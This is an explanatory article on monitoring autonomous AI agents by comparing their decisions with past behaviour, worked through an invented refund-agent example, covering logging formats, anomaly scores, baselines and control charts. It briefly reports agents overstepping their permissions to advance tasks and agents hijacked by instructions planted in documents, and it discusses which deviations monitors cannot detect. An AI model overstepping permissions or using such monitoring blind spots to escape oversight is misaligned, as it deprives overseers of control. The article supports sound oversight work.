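# Monitoring autonomous agents for decisions that deviate from their history

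## What deviation monitoring does

Deviation monitoring supervises AI agents by comparing what they do now with a record of what they did before. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions, usually through software tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and gives running code, calling outside services and messaging other agents as typical actions. The organisation that runs the agent lets most of its decisions take effect without anyone reading them. A program measures how much each decision, or each whole session, differs from past behaviour, and people read the ones that differ most. A session is one run of the agent on a task from start to finish, which many papers call a trajectory or trace.

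In an invented example, a retailer uses an agent to decide refund requests. The agent decides 10,000 requests a day and approves 60% of them. The retailer's reviewers can read 100 cases a day. Fifty of the agent's decisions each day are isolated serious errors, such as a refund to the wrong account or a refund for goods that nobody bought. The base rate, which is the share of all decisions that are bad, is 0.5% for these errors. The agent also makes a systematic error, which is an error that recurs whenever the same condition holds. Prepaid cards account for 5% of requests, or 500 a day, and since launch the agent has wrongly refused 300 of those each day without the retailer noticing.

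### Why people read only the exceptions

The refund team would need 100 days to review a single day's decisions. The retailer could hire a hundred times as many reviewers, but then those people could decide the refunds themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that effective oversight, even where it remains possible, can cost so much that it undermines the reason for using an agent. Partial review also takes a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. Refunds are a different task, but at the lower rate the retailer's team would have to review nearly 3,000 cases a day. If the team instead picked its 100 cases at random, it would find one of the isolated errors every two days on average.

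*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats oversight as a problem of allocating attention. A supervisor may be able to follow one agent in detail, but not hundreds, so someone has to decide which behaviour deserves scrutiny and when an agent should stop and ask.

Volume is only part of the difficulty, because people who have to approve every action tend to stop looking. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask users for permission before each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, but most of the commands were probably safe, and a perfectly careful user would have approved them too. An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, and partway through each session one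 prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The exact rates deserve some caution, because the testers had none of their own code at risk and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The artificial setting does not obviously explain the decline, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people.

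*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and traces it to familiar weaknesses: reviewers over-trust automated output, and repeated requests wear down their scrutiny until they approve by reflex. Developers who check an agent's work afterwards save effort more deliberately. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that they skim, using the agent's plan as a proxy for how it worked and test results as a proxy for correct code. The study regards these habits as necessary adaptations, not laziness, but they can still fail. In a controlled experiment described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects, because their generic checks could not have exposed them.

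People with more practice seem to move towards supervision by exception on their own. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic suggests that they have stopped approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

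*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues for concentrating reviewers' attention because, if every action gets the same depth of review, the burden grows directly with the number of actions, and at fixed capacity each case gets less scrutiny. The evidence that concentrating attention catches more is weaker than the argument. It comes from an artificial arena for covert misbehaviour, and the book acknowledges that it has no measurements of the time reviewers spent or the defects they missed.

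### The exception principle

The idea is older than computers. *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1911), first presented in 1903, describes a manager "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports", who initials every one and believes that this keeps him in touch with the business. Taylor's "exception principle" holds that the manager should receive only condensed, comparative reports. An assistant first goes over them and points out "all of the exceptions to the past averages or to the standards", both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager can then get a view of the whole in a few minutes, which leaves him time to think about policy and study the fitness of the important men under him.

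Managers came to call the method management by exception, and Bittel (1964) wrote a 320-page book about it, *Management by exception*. By then or soon after, it was doctrine in the US Army. In *Management by Exception*, Simpson (1971), the colonel in charge of the M60 tank project, remarks that logistics officers had been thoroughly indoctrinated in the principle. They set limits and spend only enough effort to keep their material within them. Their practice is narrower than that of Taylor, whose summaries still covered every element of the business and who also wanted to hear about unusual successes.

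Taylor's phrase also conflates a standard, which expresses somebody's considered view of how the work should go, with a past average, which only records how it went. His own book contains a good reason to keep them separate. Shortly before he introduces the exception principle, Taylor complains that hardly one establishment in a hundred had a standard way of tightening the belts that drove its machines; the rest left it to whoever ran the machine. He had followed all the belts in one shop for nine years, and those that a trained labourer maintained by a standard method averaged twice the pulling power of the others, with a fraction of the stoppages. If Taylor's assistant had compared a month's belts with the past averages in an ordinary shop of the period, he would have found nothing to report, because the belts had always delivered about half the power they could have.

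Management by exception therefore assumes that the normal case is acceptable. Depending on the basis for comparison, this means either that the standard was set well or that the past was good enough to repeat. Designs for agents combine the two, much as Taylor did. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), routine work proceeds on its own while it stays within a declared envelope, and the orchestrator, the component that coordinates the work, can request human review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising cost. The envelope is a standard, while unusual behaviour is a departure from past averages, which is what deviation monitoring measures.

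### From record to correction

The retailer records each of the refund agent's decisions along with the facts behind it, such as the amount, the reason for the return and the means of payment. It uses a period of that record as the baseline for judging new behaviour. A program then scores each new decision for its deviation, which is its measured difference from the baseline. A refund of ten times the usual amount would score high, whether or not the customer was entitled to it. A score at or above the threshold produces an alert, and a deviation that triggers an alert is called an exception. A reviewer reads the case and decides whether the agent made a mistake. If it did, the retailer pays or recovers the money and, where possible, corrects the agent as well. The exception filter is the rule that determines which decisions people see.

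Since the reviewers can read 100 cases, the retailer has to set the threshold so that about 1% of decisions produce alerts. Three measures describe how well the alerts use the reviewers' time. Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, so catching 40 of the 50 isolated errors would mean a recall of 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable decisions that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that concern a bad case, and it falls when bad cases are rare. Acceptable decisions outnumber the isolated errors by nearly 200 to one, so even a low false-positive rate can fill the reviewers' day with unusual decisions that need no correction.

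Gradual change over many decisions, called drift, may not show in any single decision. If the agent's approval rate rose from 60% to 70% over a few months, each extra approval might look ordinary. To catch drift, the retailer can keep a control chart, which plots a measured quantity over time with limits computed from a reference period, and investigate any day when the approval rate falls outside those limits.

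An exception filter need not use history. According to AINews, a monitor at OpenAI went through tens of millions of sessions of internal coding agents in about five months. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in ten thousand, set off alerts of moderate severity and went to people for review. Many of them came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. The monitor was a language model that judged the behaviour in each session rather than measuring its distance from a baseline. Such a monitor could in principle flag a bad action that agents perform every day, provided that it classifies the action as bad.

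### Unusual, wrong and harmful

A deviation score indicates whether a decision is unusual, not whether it is wrong or harmful. In practice, a decision can be one of these without being the others.

Suppose the retailer recalls a faulty kettle, and a hotel asks for a refund on eighty of them. The agent pays a larger sum than any in its record, which is highly unusual but correct. Simpson gives a real case from army stores, though his limits were standards and not past averages. His office checked 25 types of tank filter under one command, and eight failed. Four had no master record there, because one had changed its stock number and another supply centre managed the other three. The remaining four appeared to be short of stock, but none was. The outstanding quantities for two of them were sufficient, the recorded stock of the third was an error, and a recent purchase had already replenished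 the fourth. The search did find records that needed correcting.

Harm is not closely tied to error either. If the refund agent pays a claim one day after the return period has ended, it breaks the retailer's rules but costs the retailer very little. A refusal that follows the rules may leave a customer unable to pay the rent. Anthropic separated the two when it compared its automatic check with manual approval. A model re-graded sessions that the company's safety pipeline had already flagged, on separate scales for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for harm, and deleting rows from a production database scored 7 out of 10. The deletion is just as harmful if the user asked for it, but then it is hardly the agent's mistake. Actions that scored 7 or above for harm and that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared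 in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones.

For a filter based on history, the most important mismatch is a decision that is usual but wrong. Ackoff (1967), in *Management Misinformation Systems*, describes a company division that had run a computerised stock-control system for about a year. The division had bought some $2 million worth of equipment and wanted to replace it at several times the price. The chairman asked Ackoff for advice. Ackoff requested a list of about thirty parts that had been overstocked when the system was introduced, and began plotting the stock of the first one from old daily reports. He found that the program confused the maximum stock level with the reorder level. It reordered the part as soon as stock came down to the permitted maximum, so stock never fell much below it. The system's designer was surprised and told Ackoff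 that by sheer luck he had found one of the few errors. Ackoff then found the same error in more than half of the parts on the list.

Ackoff roughly calculated that the new system cost almost $150,000 a month more than the manual system it replaced, mostly in excess stock. His list of parts was not a random sample, so the error may have affected a smaller share of all parts than of those on the list. Still, anyone who compared one month's orders with the previous month's would have found the system behaving as usual. The managers could have asked Ackoff's simple questions themselves, but they did not feel competent to do so.

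Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that writers on management by exception had said very little about what an exception is, and proposed defining it as "a significant change with an identifiable cause". The refund agent's wrong refusals do not meet this definition. They have an identifiable cause, the prepaid card, but the agent wrongly refused 60% of prepaid requests in its first week and still does, so there has been no change. These refusals are six times as numerous as the isolated errors, and any baseline the retailer builds from the agent's history will include them as normal behaviour.

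## Recording decisions and defining a deviation

Suppose a customer tells the retailer that the coffee machine she bought for $180 has stopped working, and asks for her money back. The refund agent deals with her message in one session of five tool calls:

1. Look up the order. Result: one coffee machine, $180, credit card, delivered nine days ago.
2. Check the returns policy for faulty kitchen goods. Result: customers have 30 days to claim.
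3. Issue a refund of $180. Result: no reply from the payment service.
4. Issue a refund of $180. Result: success.
5. Email the customer: "We have refunded $180."

The payment service had issued the first refund but failed to confirm it, so the customer received $360. This is one of the day's 50 isolated errors. A detector can find it only if the retailer recorded the right facts and compares them with something that makes a double payment stand out.

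### What a usable record holds

A usable record contains the task, the person who gave the instruction, the agent's identity and version, every tool call with its arguments and result, and the final outcome. If an agent refunds a customer who wanted a replacement, every tool call looks ordinary, and a reviewer could not recognize the error without knowing the task.

Who gave an instruction matters when the action is right only if someone with authority ordered it. A refund after the return period is acceptable if a manager ordered it, but not if a customer got it by posing as a manager. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a proposed project at the US standards institute that would study ways to trace an action to the agent that performed it, and then to the human who delegated the permission.

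The version number helps distinguish a change in the agent from a change in the work it receives. If approvals jump on the day a supplier replaces the underlying model, a retailer without version numbers may look for the cause among its customers. In the coffee-machine case, the most useful records are the arguments and results of the tool calls. A list of tool names alone shows two refund calls, which could concern two orders. The arguments show that both calls concerned the same order, and the missing reply explains why the agent tried twice.

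The final outcome should come from the payment service's books and not from the agent, whose email reports half of what the customer received. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) follows this rule. It records eight things about each action: what the agent proposed, which automatic checks ran, whether a human approved, what command actually ran, what changed as a result, which sources the agent had consulted, which code versions were loaded and who delegated the work. For what changed, it records the observable effect, "not the agent's interpretation of it". Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In tests on synthetic workloads, a search for events where an automatic check had intervened returned only relevant results from the structured record, while 1.3% of the results from a plain text search were relevant. The recorder protects only the events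 that reach it, and its designers do not claim that every event will.

They deliberately leave out the agent's reasoning because reasoning text varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and because some providers may forbid customers to log it. In guidance issued in May 2026, however, the Five Eyes security agencies tell operators to monitor internal reasoning along with prompts, tool calls and actions, and to cross-check agents' reports against system logs, according to TechInformed. If the refund agent wrote "prepaid cards do not qualify" before each wrong refusal, anyone who read a few of its explanations would discover the systematic error. But a model's explanation may not match what drove its decision, so reasoning can only supplement the other fields.

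In practice, logs often lack some of this information. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of agents built on large language models (LLMs). Logging systems commonly kept inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer kept reasoning or the permissions behind an action. Default settings can also leave out the task. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft format from an open-source project for software monitoring, has fields for the agent's name, version and conversation, but it leaves out the chat history and the agent's standing instructions unless someone switches them on.

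Privacy is a good reason to leave raw content out of a log, but the method used affects which deviations a monitor can detect. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing hashes of tool inputs and outputs instead of the raw content. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from the data. An auditor can later check whether a given amount matches its hash, but the hashes of $180 and $181 bear no resemblance to each other, so a program can't tell from hashes alone that a refund was ten times the usual size. The retailer can safely hash account numbers, which only need to match, but it has to keep amounts readable or extract what it needs before hashing them.

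### Recording at a gateway

Code inside the agent can capture prompts and plans as they arise. A gateway, a server that all the agent's tool calls pass through, captures only the traffic between the agent and its tools. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) use a gateway in *TraceAegis*. Their detector compares the order and content of tool calls with past normal sessions. It needs only each tool's input, output and place in the sequence. They chose this minimum because a company that deploys an agent often cannot obtain its detailed prompts or reasoning.

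This approach would let the retailer monitor an agent rented from a supplier that keeps the agent's prompt secret. The record also comes from outside the agent, so a mistaken summary by the agent cannot distort it.

Liu and colleagues illustrate what such a record can reveal with an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. Its first two tools look up symptom keywords and analyse the patient's description, and later tools fetch checklists from the departments. If a department's tool runs before the symptom lookup, the order is wrong. If a patient with foot pain is sent to ear, nose and throat, the order is familiar but the department does not fit the symptom. This second mistake is visible in the gateway's log because the word "foot" passed through a tool. If the agent had misread the message and entered "ear pain" at the start, the log would have been consistent despite the error,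 because every later call would have matched the first.

A gateway also does not record decisions that involve no tool call, or actions that bypass it. Wang and colleagues add that records from such boundaries contain less of the agent's context, so someone has to work out which session each call belongs to. Only a few of the systems they reviewed combine internal and external recording.

### The AEBA draft

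*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists the lack of a unified format for agents' records among the field's central open problems. In *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, Sharif (2026) proposes a format designed for deviation monitoring. The document is an internet draft, not a standard. Internet drafts are working papers that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted this first version in his own name on 15 April 2026. It was not in any of the task force's publication streams at the time, and it expires on 17 October 2026.

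Each AEBA event has ten mandatory fields: the format version, an event identifier, the agent, the system it runs on, the time, a running number, a hash of the previous event, the event's type, its broader category and the details. The agent or its host system signs each event cryptographically. The running number and the hash expose gaps if somebody deletes an event. In the draft's example, an agent calls a payment tool for 2500 US dollars, the call takes 142 milliseconds and the outcome is "allowed". This outcome means the system let the payment through, whether or not anybody owed the money.

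The format has no mandatory field for the task, the instructing person or the agent's version, although separate events report model changes and users can add their own details. Its minimum description of normal behaviour includes little about the content of decisions. It covers the rate and mix of events, the number of different tools, the cost per task, the concentration of payments among recipients, the agent's peer group and, where relevant, its working hours. These measures would show the coffee-machine session only as one extra payment on a busy day.

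A program computes a deviation score between 0 and 1 for each event from the event rate, the mix of categories, the choice of tool and agreement with the peer group. Sharif leaves the weights to whoever implements the format. He acknowledges that AEBA cannot detect behaviour that is "permanently within baseline but intrinsically malicious". The same limit applies to the refund agent's wrong refusals of prepaid cards.

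### What can deviate

A single action is the smallest thing that can deviate. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares actions by the tool the agent selects, the arguments it supplies and how it structures its calls. It measures the effects on security and on the task separately, since a changed action may affect neither. In the coffee-machine session, neither refund call is odd by itself, and the error appears only in the session as a whole. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise treat harm as a property of the sequence of actions, and OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents evaluates whole sessions.

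Other deviations can't be found in any single session. Drift, such as a slow rise in the approval rate, shows only when the retailer compares the agent with its own past. If the retailer ran ten copies of the agent and one approved 75% of requests while the others stayed near 58%, it would need to compare the copies with each other. Some patterns show only when all the decisions are viewed together. A fraudster could send 40 small claims to the ten copies, four to each, and have all the money paid into one bank account. No copy would receive enough claims to look unusual.

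*Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) defines its subject as the search for patterns in data that do not conform to expected behaviour, and distinguishes point, contextual and collective anomalies. A point anomaly is a single item that stands out from all the other data, such as a refund of $40,000 from an agent that has never paid more than $3,000. A contextual anomaly is an item that is unusual only in particular circumstances. The survey's example is a temperature of 35°F, which may be normal in winter but anomalous at the same place in summer. Similarly, a refund of $600 is ordinary for a television but anomalous for a phone case. A collective anomaly is a set of related items that is unusual together, even if each item is ordinary, like the 40 small claims.

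The kind of anomaly depends partly on the unit being examined. For a program that examines one action at a time, the double refund is a collective anomaly made of two ordinary payments. If the program examines sessions and computes the total refunded as a share of the price, the same error becomes a point anomaly, which is much easier to detect.

Context can also hide an error. If the retailer's program uses payment method as context, it learns that refusals are common for prepaid cards and treats them as normal. If it ignores payment method, each wrong refusal is one of about 4,000 refusals that day. Either way, the wrong refusals do not count as any kind of anomaly.

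### From a log to numbers

To measure how far one session lies from the others, a program needs every session expressed as numbers, the simplest of which are counts and amounts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) defines a step as a tool name, its arguments and the result. One of its feature sets counts how often the agent calls each tool. Another has ten measures of behaviour that do not depend on the tools' names, such as the length of the session, the variety of tools, the share of calls that write or change something and the length of the results. Several of the paper's detectors use only features of this sort and never read the values of the arguments, so they could not distinguish a refund of $180 from one of $18,000.

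The order of calls needs a different treatment. *Anomaly Detection for Discrete Sequences* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar) surveys methods for sequences of symbols, such as a list of tool names. A common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Approved refunds usually follow the order look up, check policy, refund, email. The coffee-machine session has one extra refund call, so its edit distance from the usual order is 1.

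For free text, an embedding model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists and equals 1 when the directions match. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) used this method to compare prompts sent to coding agents with a small set of reference texts. The choice of reference texts affected accuracy more than the choice of embedding model, and the largest gain came from replacing abstract maxims with sentences that resembled real tasks. The retailer should therefore compare a refusal email with other refusal emails rather than with a statement about fairness. Embeddings are a poor way to check sums of money, since two emails that differ by a single digit may get almost identical lists.

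Comparing an agent with its past usually means comparing two distributions, such as the shares of approvals and refusals in two periods. The Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplies each outcome's new share by the logarithm of the new share over the old one, then adds the results. If approvals rise from 60% to 70%, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022. It depends only on the shares, so it is the same for ten decisions as for ten thousand. The divergence becomes infinite if the agent produces an outcome that never occurred in the old period, so analysts usually give unseen outcomes a small share in advance.

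The chi-squared statistic accounts for the amount of evidence. For each outcome, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds the results. Seven approvals in ten, where the retailer expected six, give a total of 0.42. A value above 3.8 would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so 0.42 is very weak evidence of a deviation. With 7,000 approvals in 10,000, the total is 417, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

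*Agent Drift* (2026) combines twelve measures into one index. It uses chi-squared to compare how often the agent calls each tool, edit distance to compare the order of calls, Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the values of tool arguments, and cosine similarity to compare the agent's answers. The index gives answer consistency a weight of 0.30 and tool-use patterns a weight of 0.25. With different weights, the same agents would rank differently.

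### Scoring the coffee-machine session

The retailer can now score the double refund by hand. It takes five features from the log and the payment records and compares them with past sessions in which the agent approved a refund. For each feature, it subtracts the average of the past sessions and divides by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. The result, called the standardised value, is the number of standard deviations the session lies above or below the average. The baseline figures, like the rest of the example, are invented.

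| Feature | This session | Baseline average | Standard deviation | Standardised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 5 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Refund calls | 2 | 1.02 | 0.14 | 7.0 |
| Total paid | $360 | $80 | $140 | 2.0 |
| Total paid ÷ price | 2.0 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 10.3 |
| Edit distance from usual order | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A simple score is the average of the five standardised values, ignoring minus signs. Here it is 4.1. A correct refund of $1,000 for a television, with the usual four calls, would score only 1.6, although the refund is nearly three times as large. Most of the difference comes from the ratio of payment to price, which is available only because the retailer thought to divide one recorded amount by another.

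Poor records would have hidden the error. If the retailer had logged only the calls that succeeded and taken the total from the agent's email, the session would show four calls and one refund of $180. Its score would be about 0.5, lower than the television's.

The score is crude. It counts the extra refund call several times, because that call also lengthens the session and changes the order of calls. Most refunds are small and a few are very large, so a logarithmic scale would suit the amounts better. The score of 4.1 is also not a probability that something went wrong. On these figures, about 2% of approved refunds, or 120 a day, involve a second refund call, and many of those may be harmless retries after a call that had actually failed.

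### History, peers, policy and task

The score of 4.1 measures how far the session is from the agent's history. This comparison is good at revealing changes, such as a new kind of error, a rare accident or a faulty update. The retailer could also compare the session with three other standards, each of which would expose different errors.

Comparing an agent with its peers can reveal an error it has always made. If human clerks in the retailer's shops approved most refund requests on prepaid cards, the agent's lower approval rate would stand out. A second copy of the agent would not help, because it would probably refuse the same customers. The retailer can also compare the agent's decisions across groups of cases. The agent approves at most 40% of prepaid requests and at least 61% of the rest. This gap is a reason to read the cases, though it does not prove an error, since prepaid customers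 might make weaker claims.

Written policy is a more direct test of whether a decision was right. Checking every recorded request afresh against the returns policy could find all 300 wrong refusals on the first day, if the policy settles those cases and the record includes the facts needed to apply it. This check would also catch the double refund if the policy forbade refunding more than the price. But policies cover only the cases their writers thought of. Liu and colleagues turned to past behaviour because comprehensive rules take extensive manual work and still leave gaps.

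Comparing an agent's actions with its assigned task can reveal that it is working towards somebody else's goal. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, uses a language model to read the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and to judge whether the latest action serves some other aim. It could flag a refund agent that sends a gift card because a document it opened contained an instruction to do so, even if the agent did this every day. AlignmentCheck needs the user's request, which a gateway record may not contain.

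An agent can also serve its task by forbidden means, for example by opening a customer's private messages without permission to settle her claim faster. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined agents that overstepped their permissions while working with several tools. Three language models judged each agent's first violation, and by majority vote they classified 85.4% of these violations as advancing the task and showing no sign of a simple mistake. Checking actions only against the task might therefore miss many violations that a check against written permissions would catch. The percentage is shaky, however, because the judges agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. They agreed on 92.4% of their labels, but almost all the labels were the same. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.045.

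## Choosing the history that counts as normal

The coffee-machine session scored 4.1 against past sessions in which the agent approved a refund, but the retailer still has to decide which past sessions to use. *Process or Product Monitoring and Control* (Prins, 2003) describes statistical process control, which factories use to monitor their output, as comparing what is happening today with what happened previously. For the refund agent, "previously" could mean the tests before launch, the first month, the last month, the work of similar agents or earlier requests of the same kind. This choice can determine whether a given day looks normal or alarming.

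Many organisations find the choice hard. In a 2026 survey sponsored by Abnormal AI, a vendor of behavioural security software, 43.6% of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents, according to IT Brew. An Abnormal AI executive told IT Brew that companies often lack a good inventory of their agents, and they can't describe the normal behaviour of agents they don't know about. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that nearly half of the respondents called their organisations not at all effective at setting and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five called them very or extremely effective. Roughly half kept baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for people's sign-ins. Yet 87% said baselining in general was mostly or fully in operation. The respondents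 were rating their own employers, and the sponsor sells software to address the problem, so the survey is better evidence of disagreement among respondents than of the quality of their baselines.

### Agents without a history

On its first day, the refund agent has no past behaviour to compare with. The retailer could start from pre-launch tests, in which the agent decides a few thousand old requests whose right answers are known. These tests are available before any customer depends on the agent, and they can show whether its usual behaviour is correct. However, they contain only the requests somebody thought to collect. If real customers ask about three orders in one message and no test case did, the first week will bring many alerts about sessions that are unusual only because of what the customers asked. If the tests were easier than the real work, the retailer will expect too few errors,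 and no alert will correct that estimate.

A trial period gives a better starting point. For two weeks the agent proposes a decision on every request while human clerks make the real one. The retailer then has a record of the agent's behaviour on genuine requests, with a clerk's decision beside each one, but it has to pay the clerks for those two weeks.

The retailer can also use the agent's peers as a baseline. If it already runs nine copies of the agent, it can compare a tenth with them from the first hour. This comparison is especially useful when the work changes for every copy at once. A surge of justified claims, for example, raises approvals in all ten copies, so none stands out. For the same reason, the comparison misses a fault that affects every copy, such as one introduced by a new underlying model. It can also make a copy look deviant every day just because that copy receives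 different work, such as only the electronics claims.

Some agents run too briefly to build up a history of their own. A software company's security chief told Help Net Security about AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. Investigators may see such an agent's network traffic without being able to tell which agent produced it. An organisation that creates agents for single jobs has to build a baseline for each type of job, such as looking up an order, and record which job each session belonged to.

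### A fixed launch period

Once the agent is running, the simplest baseline is its first few weeks. Amazon Web Services' guidance *Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of measurements for each agent, including how often it chooses each tool, completes its task or passes a case to a person. For the refund agent, this would cover 140,000 to 280,000 decisions.

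A control chart turns those weeks into limits:

limits = mean ± k × standard deviation

The usual value of k is 3. For a daily approval rate p based on n decisions, the standard deviation due to chance alone is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 10,000 decisions and 60% approval, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/10,000), or 0.49 percentage points. Three standard deviations are 1.47 points, so the limits are 58.5% and 61.5%. If nothing changes and the daily rates follow a normal distribution, about one day in 370 will fall outside these limits.

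Now suppose the approval rate begins to rise by 0.1 point a day. The expected rate passes the upper limit on day 15. But random variation can add half a point to the rate on any day, so there is a better than even chance of an alarm by day 11.

The figure of 0.49 assumes that requests are independent and that each day brings the same mix, but in a real shop Mondays may differ from Saturdays. If the daily rate varied with a standard deviation of one point, limits set at 1.47 points would produce an alarm about one day in seven. When the daily rates in the reference period vary more than the formula predicts, the retailer should calculate the standard deviation from those rates instead. The examples below use 0.49 points, the best case.

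Later behaviour can't move a fixed baseline, but the baseline becomes misleading when the work changes for good reasons. Suppose that unwanted Christmas presents, nearly all returned within the rules, raise the approval rate to 68% in January. A chart based on October will raise an alarm every day because the rate is too high, and the reviewers will find nothing wrong with the cases. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". Comparing January with the previous January would solve the seasonal problem, but a new agent has no data from the previous January, and by the time it does, the retailer may have replaced the model.

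### Bad days in the reference data

An agent is also most likely to make mistakes during its launch period, and including those mistakes in the baseline can prevent the monitor from detecting later ones. Suppose that on three of the first 30 days a fault in the policy lookup made the agent approve 75% of requests. The mean for the month rises from 60% to 61.5%, the standard deviation rises from about 0.5 points to 4.6, and the upper limit becomes 75.3%. If the same fault returned in the third month, a day at 75% would fall within the limits.

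Course notes from Auburn University give the traditional rule for factories. When a point falls outside the limits, somebody looks for a specific cause. If they find one, they correct it and remove the point from the chart; otherwise they treat the alarm as false and keep the point. Keeping unexplained points matters because a retailer that deleted every odd-looking day would make its agent seem steadier than it is, and the narrower limits would cause false alarms. Here the retailer would find the lookup fault, drop the three days and recover limits of about 58.5% and 61.5%.

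The contaminated limits would not have flagged those days, so the retailer needs another way to notice them. It can plot the days before calculating any limits. It can also use the median, which stays close to 60% however extreme the three bad days are, and measure spread by the typical distance from the median. Both methods rely on most of the history being sound, so neither can find an error that has been present since launch, such as the refusals of prepaid cards.

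A baseline that keeps updating needs a similar rule for new sessions. Sessions that raised an alert should stay out of the reference data until a reviewer has accepted or rejected them. Otherwise, unreviewed faults will become part of the baseline. Once reviewers accept a session, the retailer must add it to the reference data, or similar sessions will keep raising alerts.

### Separate baselines by type of request

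An overall approval rate can change even when the agent treats every kind of request as before. Suppose clothing makes up 70% of requests and the agent approves 66% of them, while electronics makes up 30% and it approves 46%, which gives the usual overall rate of 60%. If a big sale of televisions then raises electronics to half of all requests, the overall rate falls to 56%, about eight standard deviations below the mean. A separate chart for each category would show no change. Separate charts also reveal opposite changes that cancel out in the total, such as when an agent becomes stricter about televisions and more generous about shoes.

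Dividing decisions into more categories leaves fewer decisions on each chart. Electronics has 3,000 requests a day and limits 2.7 percentage points either side of its mean. A category with 50 requests a day and 60% approval would have limits of about 39% and 81%, so the agent could start refusing a third of the requests it used to approve without causing an alarm. More charts also mean more false alarms. If the retailer kept 40 independent charts, it could expect a false alarm about every nine days. When categories are too fine, small groups produce scattered, isolated alarms, and it makes sense to combine similar groups or chart them by the week.

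### Rolling windows and slow drift

A rolling window replaces the fixed launch period with the most recent days, so the baseline changes as the agent's behaviour does. AWS recommends this for agents whose normal behaviour evolves. It suggests weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents.

A window of only a few days gives an unreliable estimate of the standard deviation, which leads to more false alarms. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) includes a standard formula for the false-alarm rate when the limits come from a window of w independent, normally distributed values. With limits at three standard deviations, a seven-day window would give a false alarm on about 3% of days, or roughly once a month, compared with about 0.6% of days for a 30-day window.

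The more serious problem is that the window can absorb the change the monitor should detect. The same rise of 0.1 point a day brings the approval rate to 66% on day 60, when the agent approves 600 more requests a day than it did two months earlier. A 30-day window then holds expected rates from 63.0% to 65.9%, with a mean of 64.45%. The spread of those rates, together with daily chance, gives a standard deviation of about 1.0 point. The day's rate is therefore 1.55 points above the mean, or about 1.6 standard deviations, well short of the limit of three.

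A steeper rise would not help much. Suppose that approvals rise by b points a day without any noise, and that the rise has filled a window of w days. Those days lie b, 2b, 3b and so on, up to wb points, below today's rate, so their mean is b(w + 1)/2 points below it. The standard deviation of w evenly spaced values is b√(w(w + 1)/12). Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

√(3(w + 1)/w)

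The slope b cancels out. The result is 1.76 for a 30-day window and approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73, as the window gets longer. A drift ten times as steep would give the same result because it widens the limits in proportion. Noise widens the limits further without moving the mean, so the refund agent's result is about 1.6.

The rolling chart may still give some warning. Early in the drift, the window still holds mostly stable days and the limits are narrow, so a chance excess of approvals can push the rate over the upper limit. The chance of an alarm peaks at about 5% a day around day 11, and there is a roughly even chance of at least one alarm in the first month. But an investigator would see one day at about 62%, followed by days within the limits, and could easily call it a false alarm. Once the window has filled with days from the drift, isolated alarms are hardly more common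 than they would be without drift.

The retailer could use a rolling mean but keep the launch period's standard deviation of 0.49 points. The lag of 1.55 points would then be 3.2 standard deviations and raise an alarm. A drift half as fast would lag by only 1.6 standard deviations and reach 66% after 120 days.

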